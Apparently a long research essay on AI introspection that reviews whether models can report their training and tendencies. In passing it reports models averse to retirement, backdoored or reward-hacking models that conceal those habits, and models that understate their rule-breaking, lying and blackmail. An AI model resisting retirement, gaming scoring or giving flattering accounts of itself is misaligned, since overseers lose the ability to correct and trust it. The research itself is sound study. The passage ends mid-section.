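Fiora Starlight (2026) reports less peaceful answers in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written for the research group Anima Labs. The essay reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. In one reply, Claude Opus 4 describes "a tightening" at the thought of its conversations ending. The published interviews were with different models, so these answers don't contradict them, but they are a reason not to generalize from those interviews.

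Newer models object to retirement much less, according to Fiora Starlight, who suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. A simpler explanation is training. Anthropic's 2025 announcement described the problem as partly one of training models to relate to such situations "in more positive ways". If that training worked, newer models would sound calmer whether it had changed their attitude or only how they talk about retirement. The older models' distress could likewise be an attitude or only a way of talking, and it may come partly from the human writing about death in their training data.

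A retirement interview can still usefully record what a model requests. Anthropic could give Opus 3 a blog without knowing where the wish for one came from. But a model's statement about how Anthropic trained it needs independent evidence, and Anthropic is unusually well placed to look for that evidence because it has the training records.

Anthropic retired eight Claude models during 2026, and its *Model deprecations* lists 22 January 2027 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.5. Interviewers could ask Opus 4.5 about parts of its training that Anthropic has never described publicly. They could also ask another Claude model the same questions about Opus 4.5, and compare both sets of answers with Anthropic's files.

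## Can models report accurately what training changed in them?

Researchers can check what a model says about its training without access to a company's files. They fine-tune a model themselves, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to give it a tendency that nobody has written about. If none of the examples describes the tendency and the model still reports it correctly, the model can't be repeating a published account.

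Jan Betley and colleagues made this approach well known in 2025. Models they fine-tuned on examples of risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how they tended to decide between two lotteries, according to Lindsey. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another of their results, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". Merely repeating what people write about chatbots would not explain this statement.

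### Naming a new habit

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated Betley's three tasks with openly available models. In the third, a game called Make Me Say, the model tries to get another player to say a particular word without using the word itself. The model loses if the other player guesses the word.

| What the model learned to do | Example of a question | Answers that matched the training |
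|---|---|---|
| Prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write code with security flaws | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 85% |
| Get the other player to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Get the other player to say "spring" | What word do you want the user to say? Define it. | 56% |

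Many of the questions asked for a single word or number, so the model could not write out a few sample choices and look for a pattern. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that Betley's models also had no hint of the tendency in their context.

A model that guessed between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time, so the percentages mean little without a comparison. For this, Bozoukov and colleagues derived a steering vector from each fine-tuned model. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can be added to another model's activations. Adding the vector from the risk task to the original model made it call itself risk-seeking every time, while the vector from the code task did so in only about 10% of answers. The risk vector made a model call its code insecure in about 20% of answers. So the models had not simply learned to describe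 themselves as reckless or bad in general.

The success of a single vector also suggests a simple explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original is often just such a vector. Fine-tuning on risky choices may add a constant push towards risk, which makes the model choose risky lotteries and also makes it more likely to say "risky" when asked to describe itself.

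Researchers disagree about whether this is introspection. Lindsey says the models must have used privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, because training a model to take risks might also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. In that case, training would have caused a correct report without the model consulting anything about itself.

A model can learn a new habit without learning to report it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The failure was specific to listing the constraints, so it seems more likely that the model had trouble retrieving them than that it had no record of them.

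### Jason Bourne's vacuum cleaner

"Risk-seeking" is a broad description, so a model has a fair chance of guessing it. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report something much more precise. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between two products of the same kind. For example, Macbeth chose between two condos, and Thor chose between two refrigerators.

The products differed in five features, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature. A positive weight meant the character wanted more of that feature. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but the training data never included the weights.

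In one of their prompts, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The products below come from that prompt, and the weights are made up.

| Feature | Vacuum A | Vacuum B | Weight behind the choices | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −40 | 30 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 10 | −50 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 80 | 50 |
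| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | −60 | −50 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 10 | 20 |

To work out the choice, we take the difference between A and B on each feature as a share of that feature's range. Suppose these shares are −0.55, 0.15, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.20. Multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives

22 + 1.5 + 26.4 − 28.2 + 2 = 23.7.

The total is positive, so Bourne chooses A.

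The correlation between the last two columns measures how well the model describes these preferences. Both columns average zero, so if *a* stands for the actual weights and *b* for the reported ones, the formula is

*r* = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²) = 5,500 / √(11,800 × 8,800) ≈ 0.54.

A perfect report scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0. In this example, the model correctly reports that Bourne wants a large dirt capacity and a short hose, but it gets suction and noise the wrong way round. Both mistakes match what most people want, which is strong suction and little noise.

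Plunkett and colleagues calculated the correlation between the actual and reported weights across all the characters and features. They estimated the actual weights from the fine-tuned models' new choices, in case the models had not learned the intended weights exactly. They collected the reported weights in separate conversations that contained no choices, so the models couldn't infer their preferences from their own answers.

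| Stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models are a good outsider comparison because they had the same general knowledge as the fine-tuned models and lacked only the fine-tuning. Their reports were almost unrelated to the preferences, so common sense can't explain the correlation of 0.54. Squaring that correlation shows that the fine-tuned models' reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they were informative but far from precise.

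In the last stage, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The models' reports then accounted for about 55% of the variation. The highest correlation they know of from a similar test on people is about 0.80.

This further training also improved the models' reports about characters who had not appeared in the fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. This evidence is weaker, because nobody had given these characters random preferences. A model could use common sense both to choose Valjean's cereal and to say what he cares about. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own similar finding that all but the smallest model they tested could describe such preferences better than chance before any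 fine-tuning.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. As with Betley's results, fine-tuning may have disposed the models to give accurate reports without introspecting.

### Can another model predict it as well?

The original GPT-4o had no information about how the fine-tuned version behaved. A tougher test would compare a model with an outsider that had studied its behaviour closely. Felix Binder and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, asking models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. For example, a model might have to predict whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking answer to a question about charging customers for software updates.

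*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned each model to predict its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. Models still predicted themselves better than the other models could. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that another model lacks, even after training on records of that behaviour.

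But knowing what you would do is different from knowing why. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could compute its answer internally and then report the feature of that answer the question asks about. Similarly, a man can find out whether he would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, without learning anything about his sense of humour or where he got it.

The advantage may not hold in every area. Atkinson and colleagues cite a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of a model's apparent advantage at describing itself. The training also complicates the comparison. Pres, Li and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that training can make a model's behaviour and its descriptions match by changing either one. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' reports of how often they behave in certain ways seem to reflect a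 general theory of AI more than knowledge of themselves.

### Do reports and decisions share a cause?

To look for the answer inside the models, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the character experiment on the openly available Qwen3 models, training them only on choices. They compared two versions of the largest model (32 billion parameters) saved during training. The earlier version already made mostly the right choices, and the preferences behind them had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences. But the correlation between its reports and its choices was only about 0.25. In the later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

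So a model can learn to report on itself accurately just by practicing a task, but this happens long after it has learned the task, and not in every model. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports stayed poor. Two of them even tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

The difference between the two versions seems to depend partly on where the model stores its preferences. The model processes text through 64 layers in sequence, and in the later version the information about the characters' preferences was five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to appear early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it.

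A test of this idea used a 40-layer model whose reports had been poor. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became markedly more accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same examples, and both chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each small part of the weights added in this training contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports.

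Attribution similarity compares these two lists of scores. Suppose a model has three parts, which score 3, 1 and 0 for its choices. If they score 6, 2 and 0 for its reports, the similarity is 1, because the same parts matter in the same proportions. If they score 0, 0 and 5, the similarity is 0, because the reports depend on a part that doesn't affect the choices.

Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). Atkinson and colleagues checked the scores by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

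This is better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the preference driving the model's choices also helps produce its report. The finding is hard to explain if fine-tuning only taught the model a separate habit of describing itself correctly.

The measure can't yet settle individual cases because the two groups' scores overlap, and some models that reported accurately had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports through a process unconnected with its decisions, like Bernecker's imaginary patient who happens to give his age correctly. The experiments cover only simple preferences with five weights, and researchers would need to show that the method works for vaguer traits like caution or honesty.

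### Training models to describe changes in their weights

Some researchers train models to report what fine-tuning has done to them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, giving each a hidden interest in a different topic. One copy compared language models to basketball stars, but only when the user's message began with a particular code.

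They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any of the copies. They trained it on 4,660 of the copies to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on 100 others. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how close it was to the true topic. For copies of a small Qwen3 model, the average rating was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

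In a second experiment, each copy trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The stories did not include the headline. With an adapter trained for this task, the copies gave a close version of the headline and scored 4.22. But the adapter for topics was almost useless for headlines, and vice versa.

The model may not be the one doing the reporting here. After training on thousands of labelled examples, the adapter might be reading the changes from the outside, as a radiologist can describe a broken bone that the patient knows nothing about. This would fit the adapter's failure to transfer between tasks.

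Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, present evidence for the other view. They trained adapters on a wider range of behaviours, and the adapters worked on models trained in very different ways. A much smaller adapter, which made only a minimal change to a single layer, was still 69% as effective as the full version. Such a small addition can hardly contain a catalogue of possible behaviours, so the model probably already held much of the information in a form it could express. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mainly draws out an ability the model already had, though they don't claim that this meets Binder's standard for introspection.

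A serious weakness of their adapter is that it tends to make a model report behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model doesn't have them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven hidden behaviours, and its success ranged from almost perfect to none. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described the wrong behaviour, because the model had learned to report a hidden behaviour when asked and confabulated one.

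Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. This detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many invented ones. Anyone using the method must already have the training data, but they could still learn something new from the reports. For example, one model's reports reflected that it had become harmful in ways that were not obvious from its data.

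### Knowing the habit without remembering the lessons

A woman bitten by a dog at age two may accurately report that she is afraid of dogs without remembering the bite that caused her fear. Similarly, a fine-tuned model that calls itself risk-seeking can describe what training did to it without recalling any of the training examples.

The wording of a question can make a model's report of its present tendency sound like a memory of training. Bozoukov and colleagues told models that fine-tuning had changed how they chose between two lotteries, and asked in which way. A model could answer "risk" without remembering the training, because it had already been told that the training took place and only had to report its present tendency.

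Even a perfect report of the five weights in Plunkett's experiment would not identify the training examples, because many different sets of 50 choices are consistent with the same weights. A model could state Jason Bourne's preferences exactly and have no information about which vacuum cleaners were in its training examples.

The adapters show a similar limit. Goel and colleagues trained one to name the code that activated each hidden topic. It failed for all 100 test copies of each of the five models they tried, which is no better than guessing a three-digit code. They suggest that naming a topic is easier because the model only has to start behaving as it was trained to, while finding the code would require it to work backwards from its own reaction.

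Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. The adapter's reports revealed the willingness to comply in seven of the nine, but didn't mention the cipher. The omission didn't surprise the researchers, because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. A model may therefore report what it learned to do more easily than what it read while learning it.

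Another test model had learned dozens of ways to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. It acknowledged 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores, although that was the purpose of all the habits.

The invented headlines are closer to recall, because a model that describes a dragon boat race is reporting what its training documents were about. However, as with Claude Opus 4.5 and its character document, the model retained the content but not a memory of learning it.

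Researchers could test whether a model remembers the training examples themselves by teaching two copies the same tendency with examples that differ only in an incidental detail. One copy could learn to take risks from lotteries set in Spain, and the other from identical lotteries set in Norway. Both should then call themselves risk-seeking. If each could also name the right country, its answer would depend on the examples and not just on the habit they produced. The correct answer might still reflect only a stronger association with Spain or Norway, so researchers would have to check whether the country also appeared in unrelated answers.

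No published study seems to show a model reporting particular training events without special help. The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues comes closest, but their model reported which training stage a name came from only after extra training on that question, and its answers were not about individual training examples.

The signal the model relied on may not be a record of dates, either. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an old set of names at the end of training, the model's activations for those names shifted to the position of the most recent set. Training for longer on one set also shifted its names in the "recent" direction. A model using this signal could mistake something it was trained on many times for something it was trained on recently.

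## Are a model's self-descriptions about itself or about AI in general?

Researchers who fine-tune a model to take risks know what they changed and can compare the model with the original. Someone chatting with an ordinary assistant has neither advantage. If they ask how often it would abandon a correct answer because a user disagreed, and it says "rarely", it may be describing itself, or it may be giving the answer that any system trained on enough text about AI assistants would give. Psychologists faced a similar problem with people in the 1970s.

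### People who explain themselves as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people think of a plausible cause for that kind of behaviour, and this feels like looking inward. For instance, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

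In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, reported that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating.

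Nisbett and Bellows measured a detail's true effect by comparing the average ratings with and without it. They also asked outsiders who never saw the file questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
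| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Eacott and Crawley later used a similar comparison to test Loftus's hypothesis about memories from age two.

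The experiment has several weaknesses. Each correlation compares only five numbers, one for each detail, so the 0.14 for sympathy is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. The true effects are also averages, so a reader who disliked the applicant for spilling coffee, and said so, could have been right about herself even if the spill made no difference on average. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they deliberately included combinations of details and ratings on which they expected readers to be wrong.

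*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants might have been responding to what they thought the experiments demanded. It also called the comparison with outsiders confounded. One reason to doubt this test is that two people can reach the same answer by different routes. If a man burns his hand on a stove, he and a bystander will both say that the stove caused his pain, but only he feels it. So an insider who is only as accurate as an outsider may still be introspecting. But the readers mostly made the same mistakes as outsiders, which is harder to explain if they had access to the real causes.

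Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest recent evidence on the other side in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as looking at only one feature.

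The average correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier work. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice and could earn money for being right did.

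These observers had far more information than Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, so beating them is good evidence of introspection. The two results are compatible, though, because people may know which considerations they weighed without noticing what else affected them. Morris and colleagues asked about listed features that people had deliberately compared a hundred times, while Nisbett and Bellows tested for influences few people would suspect, such as expecting to meet the applicant.

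### Nine tests of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, September 2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. It covers twelve models from six companies, counting three frontier models twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without.

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations. Two were set at a simulated airline service desk and measured how often a model broke company policy for an insistent customer and how often it passed the customer to a human. Five others measured demographic bias, the use of forbidden tools, exam knowledge, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, and choosing wrong exam answers that earn more points. The last two measured lying under pressure and harmful acts such as blackmail in fictional scenarios.

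Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the behaviour occurred in each. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. A high correlation means that the model tended to predict higher rates for the conditions where it misbehaved or failed more often, even if its predictions were too high or too low overall.

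Even a perfect prediction would not score 1, because the measurements are partly luck. If a model really gives in half the time, its rate over 20 questions will typically be about 11 percentage points too high or too low. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect. If a perfect predictor has a correlation of *c* with one set of measurements, two independent sets should have a correlation of *c* × *c* with each other, so

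noise ceiling = √(correlation between two sets of measurements).

For example, if the two sets have a correlation of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a prediction that scores 0.24 achieves 30% of the possible score. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceilings by simulating repeated measurements. They excluded results with a ceiling below about 0.71, where a low score might reflect only poor measurement.

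They also estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, the share that is specific to the model is at most about

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, this share is 56%. The actual estimates ranged from about 4% for exam knowledge to about 97% for breaking airline policy. The same exam subjects are hard for most models, so a model could predict its exam results well without any information specific to itself. Predicting whether it would break airline policy would require much more of that information.

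### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

Blandfort and Pawar varied the information in the question and whom the question was about. This table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the target model's behaviour.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
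| The model's results in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's results in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of their rates | 0.53 |

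A model given only a description of the situation could say almost nothing useful about its own behaviour. Seeing the exact test items helped, but the model did about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −0.10 to 0.03).

The 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels out some of their individual errors. The model itself gave only one set, which puts it at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. Scored this way, the answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others, a difference of only 0.02.

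Models didn't predict better from their own records than from other models' records either. In a separate check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's results as well as their own and predict the rest. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

However, after Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' average behaviour could predict, a model's predictions from exact test items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour (95% confidence interval, 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation may reflect a little self-knowledge, mostly about demographic bias and giving in to users, or a careful reading of the test items that picked up something the average had missed.

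The main findings are fairly trustworthy because Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen predictions before scoring the final data. Nine held exactly, one held in part, and three failed. In one of the failures, an apparent sign of self-knowledge in the earlier data, on exam knowledge and forbidden tools, did not reappear. The results are weakest for the simulations with many steps, because the models saw only the opening situation and had to guess how a long interaction would develop. The airline evaluations also had only seven conditions each in the final data, including the policy test, where a model had the most to know about itself.

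Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people get many of their explanations from their culture. A model that draws on this picture can describe itself partly correctly, because it is an AI assistant, while giving little information about itself in particular.

### Llama and the user who disagrees

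*Strangers to Themselves* illustrates the method with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Llama answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. For each exam subject, the paper measures the share of correct answers that Llama abandons.

Blandfort and Pawar described this situation to Llama and asked how often it would change its answer, and how often a capable AI assistant would. Llama's estimate was 0% in both cases, and its estimate for itself was the same for every subject.

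Suppose Llama gave in on 10% of law questions and 40% of physics questions. Predicting 0% for both would be too low and would miss that Llama gave in more often on physics. Correlation is undefined when predictions don't vary, so Blandfort and Pawar scored it as zero in such cases.

Llama did better when it saw the exact questions and the user's objections, with a correlation of 0.20. But the average behaviour of the other models had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's, and calculating that average didn't require asking Llama anything. With so few subjects, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the averages across all the models and evaluations are much better evidence.

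Some models' predictions on this test were consistently backwards. They rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they most often gave in. A model could therefore have some information about its behaviour and still give a misleading answer.

### What changes when the question says "you"

Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering but not more informative. On the six evaluations that measured clearly harmful behaviour, models' predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models had seen the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for other agents.

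A model's flattering answer about itself can be more accurate than its answer about AI agents in general. From a description alone, models predicted their overall rate of choosing wrong exam answers for extra points almost exactly, but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31 percentage points. Across all nine evaluations, though, their answers about themselves were 19 points below their measured rates, while their answers about agents in general were 7 points below. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of flattering answers after seeing the final data, so it needs an independent test.

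Clearer questions could make the denials stronger. One small Gemini model at first predicted it would choose the high-scoring wrong answers 75% of the time. When the question explained the test and described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%.

The models might have concealed accurate self-knowledge. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without requiring the model to report that behaviour directly. In the six smaller models, these estimates did not correlate with actual behaviour. That makes simple concealment less likely, although a model trained to deny something might also leave it out of the count.

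Another possibility is that the two questions call for different kinds of answer. If someone asks a woman whether she would break a promise, she may say "no" to express a rule she tries to follow, but if someone asks her how often people break promises, she will estimate a frequency. The models' answers fit this pattern. In one comparison, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents.

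The answer "I would not do that" may therefore be a sincere statement of a rule but a poor prediction of what the model will do. To predict its behaviour, it would be better to measure how a similar model behaves or, if that isn't possible, to ask how AI agents in general would behave.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium-sized models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the four evaluations where comparison was most reliable. The larger models' predictions about themselves from a description alone scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The study therefore detected no gain, but it can't rule out a modest one.

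When given the exact items, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. But the larger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, and their scores did not fall when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. The larger models may have become better at predicting how an AI assistant would respond to a particular question, without learning how they differ from other assistants.

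The method also gives a model no credit for correctly predicting that it will never misbehave. GPT-5.5 did not use the forbidden tools in any of the final conditions, so a prediction of 0% would have been right, but Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude this result because there was no variation to predict. Including it would not have shown self-knowledge, since every model gave the same denial, including those that used the tools.

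### Training a model on its own record

Researchers could try to teach a model about itself by measuring its behaviour and training it to report the results. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, used a version of this approach. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each model answered "yes" to various kinds of question. The models became much better at predicting how often they would answer "yes", but the fine-tuning also changed how often they did so.

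Suppose a model agrees with 60% of a certain kind of statement, and researchers train it to report that figure. This adjusts the same weights that determine when it agrees, so the new model might agree with 70%. Its answer of 60% would then correctly describe the old model. The researchers could measure the rate again and train the model on the new figure, but that could also move the rate, so they would have to repeat this until training no longer changed the behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, a Gemma model changed so little that it nearly reached this point in one round, but Llama changed a lot, and its answers partly described the model as it was before training.

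The training also taught the models less about themselves than it seemed to. Their self-reports improved on the demographic bias evaluation, but fine-tuning had also made the models more typical, so their behaviour became easier to predict from other models' average behaviour. Some of the improvement remained after subtracting this effect, but it didn't extend consistently to other kinds of behaviour.

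In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%. Its score for predicting its general behaviour from descriptions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar propose that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it will give, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. A tendency across hundreds of situations, however, may never appear in the activations for any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar have not tested this explanation by looking inside the models.

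Plunkett and colleagues' models successfully described Jason Bourne's general preferences, which may be hard to reconcile with this explanation. But those preferences were simple and fixed, whereas a tendency to give in to users probably has many causes and varies by subject. Models may be able to report a simple rule they have learned even if they can't sum up a complicated pattern in their behaviour.

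### A near-twin as the outsider

Comparing a model with others can exaggerate its self-knowledge. Suppose model A's answers match A's behaviour better than they match model B's. A may have introspected, but the same result could occur if A and B had learned different things, because A's answers and behaviour would both reflect what A learned. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by including almost identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

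They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The direct measure of a model's preference was the difference between the log probabilities it gave the two sentences:

Δ(direct) = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

For the other measure of the model's preference, Δ(asked), they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from the model, whereas they must estimate rates of misbehaviour from samples.

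If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's. Song and colleagues correlated each model's Δ(asked) with its own Δ(direct) and with every other model's. They then checked whether a model predicted itself better than its similarity to the other models would explain.

The study found no evidence that models have special access to themselves. Similar models predicted one another better than dissimilar ones did, and a model predicted itself about as well as this effect of similarity would suggest. Most models judged the sentences accurately by both measures, so they had understood the questions. But within the same model, the two measures never correlated above 0.25 on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to make a comparison useful.

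In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense or random words with no correct continuation, so on those texts a model's answers and probabilities could not agree merely because both were right. The result was the same, and it also held when they looked only at the larger models.

Song and colleagues' test is careful, but its questions were about English rather than the model. When asked which sentence is better English, a model may sensibly apply what it has learned from grammar books rather than report which sentence it would be more likely to write. A person who says "ain't" every day might still call it incorrect. Linguists treat people's judgements of sentences as evidence of their inner knowledge of language, and the experiment gives good reason not to treat models' judgements the same way. It is weaker evidence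 that a model could not report its own probabilities if asked. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

### Asking about training instead

Neither Blandfort and Pawar nor Song and colleagues asked models how developers had trained them, so their results bear on that question only indirectly. A model's tendencies are still in its weights when it answers, while most training documents have left only a faint trace there. If models draw mainly on general knowledge of AI even to describe their present behaviour, they probably do the same when they describe their training.

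However, someone can be bad at predicting their behaviour and still remember their past. A man may not know how he will act at a party next week but remember his first day at school. Likewise, Claude Opus 4.5 could recite much of its character document, whether or not it can predict how often it will give in to a user.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting a control that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for studies of stockbrokers. The brokers would say how they weighed information about a share and how an average broker or a particular colleague would weigh it. Researchers could ask a model about its own training, a typical assistant's training, and another named model's training. They could put the same questions to other models, as in the comparison suggested for Claude Opus 4.5, and check every answer against the developer's records.

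The choice of questions would matter a great deal. Suppose researchers ask 40 yes-or-no questions about a model's training, and for 30 of them the true answer is the usual one for AI assistants. A model that describes a typical assistant will score 75%, which may look like memory, but it will have got all ten of the unusual facts wrong. If a model instead got seven of those ten right, and a near-twin with more typical training got only one right when asked about the same model, the first model would seem to have information that the near-twin lacked.

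The OLMo models would be a good starting point because their training data is public. Researchers would have to train a second, nearly identical model with a few deliberate differences, such as a different mix of sources or an extra stage of post-training, and keep descriptions of those differences out of both models' data and context. The versions with different random starting numbers would not be enough, since they have nearly the same history.

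The questions should also cover some facts that would make a developer look bad. A model might deny that its developer trained it on pirated books but say that AI companies often use them. Asking about both the model and AI companies in general would show whether the word "you" changed the answer, and the training records would show which answer was right for that model.

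## What do models report about choices and reasoning they can no longer see?

Developers train a large model over months, and outsiders can rarely check its output about that training. A choice the model made a minute ago in a chat is much easier to study, because researchers can read the whole conversation, repeat it and change one line.

Suppose a user asks a model to think secretly of a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "done". It replies "done", and when the user later asks which number it picked, it answers 7. If the model wrote nothing except "done", it had no earlier choice of 7 to remember, whereas we would assume that a friend who gave the same answer had picked 7 at the start and remembered it.

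### Why there is no number behind "done"

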